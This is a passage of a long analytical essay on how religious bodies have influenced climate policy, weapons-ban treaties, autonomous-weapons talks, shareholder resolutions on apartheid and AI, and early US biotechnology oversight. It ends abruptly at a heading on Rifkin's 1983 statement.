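The Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016, and the Holy See joined it in 2022. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026 under President Trump. Nearly every other country remains a member, but governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Elliott notes that 2024 was the first year on record more than 1.5 degrees Celsius warmer than the pre-industrial average, the limit governments had promised in Paris to try to keep to. One such year does not breach the goal, which refers to a long-term average. Late in 2025 the United Nations estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century.

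Francis himself judged the response inadequate. On 4 October 2023 he published *Laudate Deum* ("Praise God"), a shorter letter in which he criticized people who deny or play down climate change, including some within the Church, and wrote that nobody could still doubt its human origin. He again published shortly before a summit, this time in Dubai, though illness kept him from attending. Governments there called for the first time for a transition away from fossil fuels, which he had asked for in 2015, but they set no binding schedule. Inside Climate News' *Religious Leaders May Be Key to Breaking Climate Action Gridlock, Poll Suggests* reports that, in an American poll released the same day as the letter, people with stronger religious convictions were often more doubtful about climate science.

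The encyclical had a clearer effect on Catholic institutions that already cared about the subject. The Irish bishops announced in 2018 that they would sell their fossil-fuel investments, and in 2020 the Vatican advised Catholics to avoid companies that harm the environment. Many religious orders and dioceses have made similar promises, though divestment has had little visible effect on oil companies' ability to raise money.

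Assessments around the tenth anniversary depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked. St Mary's University (2024) reported that 95 percent of Catholic organizations answering a European survey had seen a tangible effect from *Laudato si'*. But the 283 respondents were parishes, dioceses, charities and religious communities that already worked on ecology, so the survey left out parishes that had ignored the encyclical. The American sociologist Bernard Zaleha, who once hoped for a religious climate movement, told BuzzFeed News that there was "no sign of religious people saving us from climate change." These assessments can both be right, since a few hundred active organizations do not amount to a mass movement. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, told churches of the global South that November that the Paris Agreement was not failing, and that the fault lay with the political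 will of some.

Money is one limit on what the active organizations can do. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops of the European Union, reports that 93 percent of the organizations relied on volunteers for their ecological work, 37 percent relied on them entirely, and 38 percent devoted less than 5 percent of their resources to that work. These figures apparently come from the same European survey.

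## Treaties without the major military powers: landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The Paris negotiators softened their agreement so that the United States could join. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons instead sought strict bans, even if the strongest military powers stayed out. Governments adopted the three treaties in 1997, 2008 and 2017. The Holy See joined all three as a state, and churches and religious peace groups campaigned for them within mostly secular coalitions. Countries that joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions destroyed millions of weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and five European countries near Russia have left the landmine treaty.

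### Avoiding the veto

Since the early 1980s, governments have negotiated limits on indiscriminate weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Every decision there needs consensus, so one state can block it. In May 1996, talks there on landmines produced only partial restrictions. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo, under rules that let them settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and did not sign after the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

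Norway copied the method in 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. Supporters of a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. Diplomats call this approach humanitarian disarmament, because governments ban the weapon for the harm it does to civilians.

The organizers hope that a ban will also restrain countries that refuse to join. Once most governments treat a weapon as shameful, the allies of an army that keeps it may refuse to handle it, and fewer companies may want to make it. Knopf notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions relied mainly on this kind of moral argument, more than on voters or technical expertise. The weakness is that the governments that stay out are usually the ones that expect to need the weapon.

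### The Holy See as a party to the treaties

In 1962 John XXIII could only appeal to other governments. In these negotiations the Holy See was one of the governments.

| Treaty | Where governments negotiated it | What the Holy See did |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Conferences led by Canada and its partners, ending in Oslo | Signed in December 1997 and ratified in February 1998 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Conferences led by Norway and its partners, ending in Dublin | Belonged to the core group; signed and ratified on the opening day |
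| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | A UN conference in New York | Voted for the text; signed and ratified on the opening day |

The Holy See had no mines or bombs, so it gave up nothing by joining the treaties, but its ratifications counted toward the number each needed to take effect, which was 40 for landmines, 30 for cluster munitions and 50 for nuclear weapons. Ratifying also gave it a seat at every later meeting of the members, where it can propose wording and criticize other governments as an equal.

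The Holy See had its best chance to influence a treaty's text with cluster munitions, when it belonged to the core group that planned the conferences and prepared the drafts, alongside Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. But the group's members already agreed on the aim and did much of their work in private, so it is hard to identify anything in the convention that would be different without the Vatican's diplomats.

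The Holy See was one of 122 states that voted for the nuclear treaty on 7 July 2017, with only the Netherlands opposed and Singapore abstaining, so its vote did not affect the result. Its support mattered more inside the Catholic Church. In 1983 the American bishops had followed John Paul II in accepting nuclear deterrence on strict conditions. In November 2017, two months after the Holy See ratified the ban, Pope Francis condemned the "very possession" of nuclear weapons. Having promised never to have such weapons, the Holy See could hardly defend other countries' arsenals, so its treaty commitment and its teaching now reinforced each other.

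### Survivors, parliaments and churches

Religious organizations had no vote on the landmine treaty, but they had contacts with mine survivors that diplomats lacked. Six secular groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The Jesuit Refugee Service, a Catholic aid agency, worked with amputees in Cambodia, one of the most heavily mined countries, and brought some of them into the campaign. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine as a soldier, built wheelchairs at a Jesuit workshop and spoke to diplomats about his injuries. In December 1997 he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf. Nobody knows how many governments such testimony persuaded, but it kept the discussion on what mines do to people, where the military's arguments were weakest.

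The Dutch organization now called PAX grew out of the Catholic group Pax Christi Netherlands and an inter-church peace council. In 2003 it hosted the meeting in The Hague where campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. It later joined the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). With a bank and the Dutch Red Cross, it collected more than 40,000 signatures, enough to make the Dutch parliament debate a nuclear ban. In 2016 parliament pressed the government to take part in the negotiations on a ban.

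The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. PAX put the issue on the Dutch agenda by securing a debate and getting the government to take part, but it could not overcome the influence of an alliance that relies on nuclear weapons and win the government's support for the treaty.

The World Council of Churches, another ICAN partner, worked where governments were easier to persuade. It asked member churches in the Pacific and Africa to press their governments to attend the conferences on the effects of nuclear war, and then to vote for the treaty and ratify it. Nine of the first fifty ratifications came from Pacific island states.

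That is a large share, but most of these governments would probably have voted for the ban without the churches. American, British and French nuclear tests had harmed people across the Pacific, and the region's governments had agreed on a nuclear-free zone in 1985. African governments adopted one of their own in the 1990s. The churches may have mattered more for the speed of ratification, since a small foreign ministry can easily leave a treaty unsigned for years if nobody at home asks about it.

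Much of the work since then has been publicity. *Municiones en racimo* (2026), by the Spanish Catholic commission Justicia y Paz, described the latest cluster munition casualties a few days before the convention's members met in Laos.

### What happened to the weapons and the casualties

The landmine ban has the strongest record. The United Nations counts more than 55 million mines destroyed since the late 1990s and more than 30 countries cleared of them. MAG, a British charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that in 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines. Funding is a growing problem because the United States, the largest donor, froze its foreign aid in early 2025 and then ended several programs, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey.

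Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013 but have since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the treaty. This pattern suggests that membership helps but does not prove it, because both countries have also had long civil wars, and governments that expect to fight one are less likely to join.

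Armed groups are another gap, since they cannot sign treaties. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020.

The members of the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions, in 2023. Some of these governments had used the weapon not long before giving it up. Britain fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and gave them up five years later. That is better evidence that the campaign changed policy than a signature from a country that never owned any. The convention has 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapon in 2025, and none of them had signed, according to B.T.'s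 *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, the third-highest number since counting began in 2010.

The United States is the most useful test of whether a ban restrains countries that have not joined it. It never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty, yet it has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and it stopped exporting them before the landmine treaty existed. Campaigners can claim some credit for this restraint, but American forces mostly fought abroad against weaker armies, where mines were of little use. Once Ukraine was short of ammunition, the United States sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines for it in 2024. The stigma against these weapons made both decisions controversial but did not prevent them.

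The nuclear ban treaty took effect in January 2021 but has not eliminated any warheads. Seventy states have ratified it, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or begun to join, including none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the American allies under nuclear protection.

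Knopf explains that supporters knew no nuclear power or formal ally of one would join, but hoped the vote would start to strengthen the norm against the weapons. He suggests that the earlier conferences, which taught diplomats what a nuclear explosion does, may have done more to reduce the danger in the short run than the treaty itself. This is plausible, but he offers it as speculation, and officials from the countries that own the weapons were the least exposed to that teaching.

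The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their declaration they attacked the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed on an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Helping survivors is the work in which religious groups have the most experience. Members can also pursue it without the nuclear powers, although the countries that carried out the tests will not contribute.

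### The European withdrawals

Citing the security situation in their region, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five have now done so. Three other countries have joined, and the treaty still binds 162. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and investigators found that Ukraine had used mines.

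The governments that left have a serious argument. Russia never joined, has laid mines widely in Ukraine and would be free to use them in a war with its neighbors. Minefields can slow a larger army, and a small country may have only one chance to stop an invasion. But the defenders would be mining their own fields, and the mines would go on injuring farmers and children after the war. Each departure also makes the next one easier to justify.

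This setback is especially serious for the method because the organizers expected members' example to restrain countries outside the treaty, but a non-member's conduct led some members to withdraw.

Religious diplomacy did not prevent the withdrawals. Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the UN, said in October 2026 that they "threaten decades of progress in humanitarian disarmament," according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. By then all five governments had withdrawn, including those of Poland and Lithuania, where most people are Catholic. The Holy See was entitled to object as a fellow member, but the decisions belonged to national parliaments, which approved them by large majorities while a war was going on nearby.

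### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners have since sought rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. PAX, then called IKV Pax Christi, co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013. In 2014, PAX and Pax Christi International gathered religious leaders' signatures for a declaration calling for a ban. Since talks on these weapons began in Geneva that year, the Holy See has argued there for human control.

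Constantin's *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (2026) reports that, shortly before the latest conference, Pope Leo urged governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In a position paper dated 19 November 2026, the Holy See argued that moral judgement takes conscience and personal responsibility, and that machines can only calculate. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) reports that the Holy See asked for a legally binding agreement and, in the meantime, a moratorium on development. It also wants to prohibit systems that choose people as targets, according to Infovaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). On 30 November, El-Kassis extended the argument to nuclear weapons, warning that AI in command systems could leave too little time for human control.

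Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Holy See's paper cannot have persuaded them, because it is dated the day before the talks were due to end, though twelve years of similar statements may have helped. The United States and Russia were reluctant to accept limits, and the conference needed consensus. Early on 21 November, after the talks ran over, the 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some had refused the word "negotiate," the conference president said in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). It is undecided whether the rules will be binding, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down."

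The 98 states could now write a treaty elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did. They would start with more supporters than Norway had in 2007, when 46 governments endorsed its plan. But landmines were an old, cheap weapon that many officers thought they could do without. Armies are only beginning to learn what autonomous weapons can do, and the states with the most advanced systems would be the least likely to join.

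## Shareholder pressure: from apartheid divestment to AI resolutions

Unlike treaty campaigners, who needed governments to act, a religious body that owns shares can take its demand straight to a company. American churches began doing this in 1971, when the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid, the country's system of segregation and white rule. Catholic sisters and Protestant pension funds now file similar resolutions at companies that develop or sell AI. These resolutions almost never pass, so any influence must come from private agreements with managers or from lawmakers who take up the same cause.

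### From a letter to a vote

Denominations, religious orders and church pension funds invest to pay for retirement, buildings and charity. The Episcopal Church (2024) values its portfolio at about $500 million. That is far too little to decide a vote at a large company, but enough to give the church a right to speak there.

An investor with a complaint usually writes to the managers and asks for a meeting. If the talks stall, it can file a shareholder resolution, a proposal for the annual meeting that most often asks the company to publish a report. In the United States, $2,000 of stock held for three years is enough to file one. The managers may offer a concession in exchange for its withdrawal. Otherwise the shareholders vote. The board nearly always advises them to vote no, and the result rarely binds the company. Sister Susan Francois, treasurer of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace,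 told Global Sisters Report (2026) that a board could ignore even a unanimous vote. An investor that gives up can sell its shares, which campaigners call divestment, but then it can no longer file resolutions.

Many American religious investors cooperate through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), whose members also include unions, pension funds and asset managers. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) reports that members filed 436 resolutions for the 2026 season. Shareholders voted on 256 of them, companies refused to print 97, and members withdrew 58 in return for agreements with the companies. The average vote in favor was 27 percent, but this is a poor measure of support for religious campaigns, because one secular member filed most of the 255 resolutions on corporate governance. All five resolutions that Catholic sisters promoted that year failed, and the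 most popular won 14.8 percent of the vote.

Katie McCloskey of Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investment manager, told Global Sisters Report that boards have often acted on an issue after a low vote. But a company that changes course after a vote may already have been planning to.

### General Motors and the founding of ICCR

In May 1971 John Hines, the head of the Episcopal Church, wore his bishop's dress to GM's shareholder meeting in Detroit and asked the shareholders to vote for the company to leave South Africa until apartheid ended. Koonce and Lawton, two deputies to the church's governing convention, write that activists in American congregations and the Anglican Church in South Africa had pressed him to act.

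The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had historically kept nonfinancial resolutions off company ballots. Paul Neuhauser, a law professor and Episcopalian, persuaded it to allow this one, according to The Living Church. A secular group called Campaign GM had put social questions to GM's shareholders the year before, so the church did not open this route alone.

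The resolution won 2.9 million votes, or 1.3 percent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Shareholders Reject Campaign GM, Also Defeat South Africa Proposal*. Pension Boards–United Church of Christ's *From South Africa to Climate Change* gives about 3 percent, but the Crimson's figure is probably right because it was reported just after the meeting. Harvard voted its 288,160 shares with management. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist pastor from Philadelphia who had just become GM's first Black director, broke with the rest of the board and spoke for the resolution.

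GM stayed in South Africa for another 15 years, so the resolution's more immediate effect was on other churches. The Episcopal Archives' *Socially Responsible Investing* credits it with leading denominations across the country to re-examine their investments. Several joined the campaign and formed the committee that became ICCR. ICCR's *For Five Decades, A Faithful Voice for Justice* describes the coalition as only one part of the movement against apartheid.

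### Sullivan's code, the banks and the 1986 law

In 1977 Sullivan published a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, and twelve signed immediately. Companies that signed the Sullivan Principles agreed to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work, and train and promote Black employees. Churches and universities could then keep shares in companies that complied and press the rest to comply. Critics said a company could treat its own workers fairly while still paying taxes to the South African government and selling it trucks or computers. In 1987 Sullivan himself said the code had failed to end apartheid and called on companies to leave South Africa.

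Other campaigners focused on banks, because the South African government needed foreign loans. In 1966 protesters outside Chase Manhattan in New York urged customers to close their accounts. In July 1985 Chase stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, the currency fell sharply, and the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. Chase did what campaigners had demanded for almost twenty years, but it acted after an uprising in the Black townships and a state of emergency had made the loans much riskier. The protests may have made South African business less attractive to banks, but the uprising better explains the timing.

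By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. Many American states and cities also sold shares in companies with South African operations. In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. The law banned new American investment in South Africa, new loans to its government, and imports of its coal, steel and farm products. GM announced that month that it would sell its South African business to local managers, citing losses there and the slow pace of reform.

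### Whether divestment hurt anyone

When a church sells its shares, another investor buys them, so the company loses nothing directly. The share price falls only if the remaining buyers want the shares less. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether the campaign against apartheid had done financial damage by examining how markets reacted to news of shareholder pressure, new laws and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. Their main explanation was that these companies did too little business in South Africa for it to matter. They also suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares from socially responsible investors to indifferent ones.

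Defenders of divestment reply that the campaign worked by weakening apartheid's legitimacy and building support for legislation. Each proposal to divest made university trustees, city councils or pension boards take a public position on apartheid. This turned a foreign policy question into a local one, and by 1986 many members of Congress represented places where local institutions had already taken a position.

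This is plausible, and a study of share prices cannot refute it. Such a study measures reactions to news, so it can also miss pressure that builds over years. But Teoh and colleagues looked at legislation too, and sanctions do not seem to have frightened investors, so the defenders have to show that sanctions isolated the South African government politically. The churches' part is also hard to separate, because sit-ins at the South African embassy, the Congressional Black Caucus, Archbishop Desmond Tutu's appeals and television pictures of police violence all influenced Congress in the same two years. Strikes and protest inside South Africa probably did more to end apartheid than anything Americans did.

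### Weapons makers

The northern Presbyterian church endorsed the nuclear freeze in 1981 and a year later called for divestment from General Electric and Boeing because they helped perpetuate the arms race, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society. The church's peace work divided its members. In 1985 a conservative Presbyterian newspaper accused the peace movement of "consorting with the foe," and the following year opponents founded a group that published a Christian defense of nuclear deterrence.

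There is no sign that the Presbyterian call changed either company. General Electric sold most of its military aerospace business in 1993, after a long consumer boycott, but also as the Cold War ended and military budgets were falling. Wallis, who credits boycotts and divestment with helping to produce the 1987 missile treaty, notes that the company still tells customers it has left nuclear weapons work. Unlike divestment, a consumer boycott threatens sales. Shoppers could refuse to buy General Electric's light bulbs, but Boeing, which still works on American nuclear missiles, was a harder target because it sells to airlines and governments.

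### AI resolutions

ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026) lists ten resolutions on AI among the 415 that members had filed by 20 February. Others concern AI's energy use or military customers. The table gives results from 2026. ICCR members sponsored every resolution in it, but only the two with named sisters had a confirmed religious filer.

| Company | Request | Religious filer | Votes in favor | Without insiders' votes |
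|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Assess its products' effect on human rights | Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (lead) | 13% | 56% |
| Meta | Explain how it will meet its climate commitments given AI's energy demand | Adrian Dominican Sisters (co-filer) | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Meta | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | Not named | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet its climate commitments given AI's energy demand | Not named | 7.4% | Not reported |
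| Alphabet | Make a board committee responsible for overseeing AI | Not named | 3.7% | Not reported |
| Amazon | Explain how it will meet its climate commitments given AI's energy demand | Not named | 18.4% | Not reported |

Support for AI resolutions has been falling. In December 2023, about 21 percent of Microsoft's shareholders backed a request from Arjuna Capital, a secular investment firm, for a report on AI and misinformation. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. It concludes that investors let boards organize their own oversight unless a resolution identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. An Amazon resolution for a worker-oriented advisory council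 on AI won 0.001 percent.

The requests are mostly about privacy, human rights, misinformation and electricity. The Alphabet resolution on board oversight came closest to addressing the severe harms that campaigners mean by AI risk, and it received the least support of the six. Investors may find it easier to support a resolution about a climate promise the company has already made than one about a danger whose financial cost nobody can estimate.

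Private agreements have produced modest results. According to ICCR, the health company CVS agreed in 2026 to disclose more about AI and to make sure its board knew enough about AI and cybersecurity. Equifax, which sells consumer credit data, agreed to disclose the risks of its AI systems. Neither lead filer was a church or religious order. Both companies use AI but do not develop the most powerful systems.

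The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace owned Palantir shares because they had sold their fossil-fuel holdings and moved money into finance and technology. They talked to the company before they filed a resolution. In April, police arrested 15 people when protesters gathered at Palantir's New York office. The investors had stayed away to protect their dialogue with the company.

### The regulator withdraws

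Until 2025 the SEC's staff handled disputes over which resolutions a company had to include in its proxy statement. A company that wanted to leave one out asked the staff for a letter saying they would not object, and the investor could reply. In February 2025 the staff issued guidance that made exclusion easier. *Proxy Season Highlights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that investors withdrew about 160 resolutions that season, up from 66, although some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to negotiate.

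On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder resolutions until October 2026. They cited a government shutdown and a backlog of other work, according to McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game* (2025). Amazon tried to exclude twelve resolutions in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Investors could still sue, though few convents can afford a lawsuit over a nonbinding vote. New York City's pension funds sued AT&T when it left out their resolution on workforce diversity, and AT&T soon settled and put the resolution to a vote.

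In August 2026 the staff stopped answering these requests altogether (Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*). On 16 September the commission proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which makes companies print qualifying resolutions. SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority and that states should decide the matter. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reports that no state currently requires companies to print resolutions, so abolition would leave the choice to managers unless states act. ICCR (2026) called the proposal an attack on shareholders' fundamental rights. Jihyun Oh, a leader of the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), wrote to oppose it on 19 November, the day before public comments were due (PC(USA), 2026, *The Rev. Jihyun Oh urges a federal agency not to adopt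 a*). The commissioners have yet to vote on a final rule.

### Founders' votes

Even under the old rules, shareholders could not outvote the people who control several leading AI companies. Alphabet and Meta gave their founders special shares with ten votes each. At the 2026 shareholder meetings, the founders held 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta. Even if every other Meta shareholder backed a resolution, it would get only 39.2 percent of the vote.

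Minette (2026), in *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk to Investors and the Market*, shows how insider shares distort the results. A resolution to give every Meta share one vote won 26.5 percent overall but 85.2 percent of independent votes. Low totals also make it harder to try again, because the SEC's rule lets a company leave a resolution off its ballot if it has come to a vote twice in five years and won less than 15 percent the last time. By Minette's figures, a resolution at Meta needs about 48 percent of the independent votes to reach 15 percent overall, and the sisters' climate resolution won 22.3 percent of the independent votes.

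Minette also points to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and gives Elon Musk 80 percent of the votes. OpenAI is even harder for churches to influence as shareholders. When it reorganized in October 2025, its shares did not trade on any exchange, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the board, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. A church could buy Microsoft shares and ask about OpenAI at Microsoft's annual meeting, but it could not file a resolution at OpenAI.

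Under the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, new investors would have almost no control. A trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, chooses most of the board. Through a company of their own, the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else. Religious investors could buy stock and question the directors, but they could not win a vote the founders opposed. The arrangement would also stop other shareholders from forcing the company to release its models faster, so a church worried about AI might prefer it to ordinary shareholder control if it trusts the founders and trustees.

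## Religious advice and lobbying on biotechnology, from 1979 to the stem cell laws

Church investors could press only the companies whose shares they owned, but on biotechnology religious leaders went to governments. At first they asked for better oversight of genetic engineering, and later they demanded bans on human cloning and on research that destroys embryos. In 1980 three of them wrote to President Carter, and a presidential commission took up their question within months. By 2001 Catholics and evangelicals had many more votes behind them, and they helped to keep federal money out of most embryo research. They never persuaded Congress to ban cloning, although almost nobody there defended cloning a baby.

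### The 1979 conference at MIT

In 1969 the World Council of Churches began a five-year inquiry into how technology was affecting society. The World Council of Churches (1989) recalled that the biologist Charles Birch opened a debate on genetics and human behavior at its first conference of scientists, in June 1970. A much larger meeting, on "Faith, Science and the Future," ran from 12 to 24 July 1979 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with several hundred church representatives, scientists and academics attending. The two-volume *Faith and Science in an Unjust World* (World Council of Churches, 1980) contains the speeches and recommendations.

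The conference opened less than four months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the World Council of Churches, it called for a moratorium on building nuclear power plants and a major shift to renewable energy. One speaker had told the delegates, 36 years before *Laudato si'*, that the most worrisome global hazard was carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and deforestation. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide, but the delegates argued that nuclear power could not do much to cut emissions in the long term. France soon weakened that argument by getting most of its electricity from reactors.

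The churches had access to the nuclear officials they were criticizing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power, had printed *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, an ethics paper by the World Council of Churches' energy advisers, in its own bulletin. The industry also took American church opinion seriously. Christianity Today's *NCC* (1979) reports that the National Council of Churches, the main American body of Protestant and Orthodox churches, adopted a policy that spring of moving away from nuclear power. The council's general secretary, Claire Randall, said industry officials had lobbied board members to weaken the policy. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for almost three decades, but the Three Mile Island accident hurt the industry far more than any church resolution did. Orders had also already collapsed because costs were rising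 and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

The delegates acknowledged "with penitence" that scientists had helped develop weapons of mass destruction and that churches had failed to oppose them. They asked governments to reduce and eventually abolish the weapons. The World Council held a public hearing on nuclear weapons in Amsterdam in 1981, and its 1983 assembly called making, deploying or using them a crime against humanity. Its member churches changed their teaching, but no government is known to have changed its policy as a result. The conference's work on genetics mostly led to further study, including a World Council report in 1982.

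### The 1980 letter to President Carter

On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a genetically modified bacterium. Science for the People's *Perspectives on Biotechnology* (1980) carried an early response from a secular coalition of scientists, environmentalists and health workers. Religious leaders responded sooner. Four days after the ruling, Randall wrote to the president with Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference.

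They mainly argued that governments can ban a dangerous chemical such as DDT, but may be unable to recall a living thing that reproduces. They doubted that companies would put safety before profit, and feared that someone would use the technology to "correct" people to fit a vision of humanity. They wanted Carter to set up a way for a broad range of citizens to advise the government, Congress to revise the patent laws, and the United Nations to develop international guidelines, but they did not ask for a ban. They promised to study the religious questions themselves.

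Federal rules already existed, but they dealt with laboratory accidents. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines, which an expert panel called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee oversaw. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. The three leaders were asking what people would do with genetic engineering if it worked as intended, and no agency was responsible for that question.

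*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a later bioethics commission, traces what happened to the letter. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who directed a new presidential commission on medical ethics, heard about it. Carter's science adviser passed it to the commission, which agreed in September 1980 to study the subject. The commission's report, *Splicing Life* (1982), opens with cover letters to the president and Congress that name the religious leaders' letter as the origin of the study. The commissioners had checked the complaint about oversight and found it justified. Two years later they thought federal agencies were paying more attention, possibly because the commission had been asking them questions.

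This is some of the clearest evidence that religious leaders put an issue on a government's agenda, because officials recorded the connection at the time and had no reason to flatter anyone. It doesn't prove that the government would have ignored the issue without them. In July 1980, a month after the letter, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put genetically modified cells into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, violating federal rules on human subjects research. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan gives the Cline case much of the credit for bringing gene therapy under federal review. Without the letter, a review would probably have come a little later and focused more on patient safety.

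The leaders' other requests had less success. Congress did not rewrite the patent laws for living things, and in 1988 the Patent Office granted a patent on a genetically modified mouse. The churches kept their own promise. The National Council of Churches (1986) condensed its bioethics panel's book-length 1984 report into a policy statement.

### How the commission answered "playing God"

The three leaders had warned that people "who would play God" would be tempted as never before. The commission asked their organizations to appoint scholars to explain what was distinctively religious about this concern. The scholars replied that genetic engineering raised questions of responsibility but was not forbidden to human beings. They said that in the biblical religions, people are in some sense co-creators with God and have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit. The commissioners cited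 Rabbi Seymour Siegel, himself a commissioner, as one authority for this idea.

The President's Commission then considered several meanings of "playing God." If the phrase means interfering with nature, it also applies to prescribing eyeglasses. In another sense nobody can interfere with nature, because gene splicing obeys the same scientific laws as everything else. If it means acting against God's purposes, someone has to explain why gene splicing does so, and none of the appointed scholars had argued that it was wrong in itself. On the objection that gene splicing creates new forms of life, the commissioners noted that farmers had long bred mules and growers had crossed tangerines with grapefruit. They worried more about organisms that could multiply a mistake and about mixing human and animal genes. They still valued the phrase "playing God" as a reminder that people are ignorant and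 make errors.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gene splicing is forbidden in itself. It matters less as a reply to the 1980 letter, which was mainly about who would control the technology. The commissioners largely agreed with the letter on that question. They wanted an oversight body that was not dominated by scientists and was separate from the agencies funding the research. One option was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 members, most of whom could be nonscientists. The commissioners opposed stopping the research, because investors and scientists would move abroad and patients would lose possible treatments.

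### Rifkin's statement of June 1983

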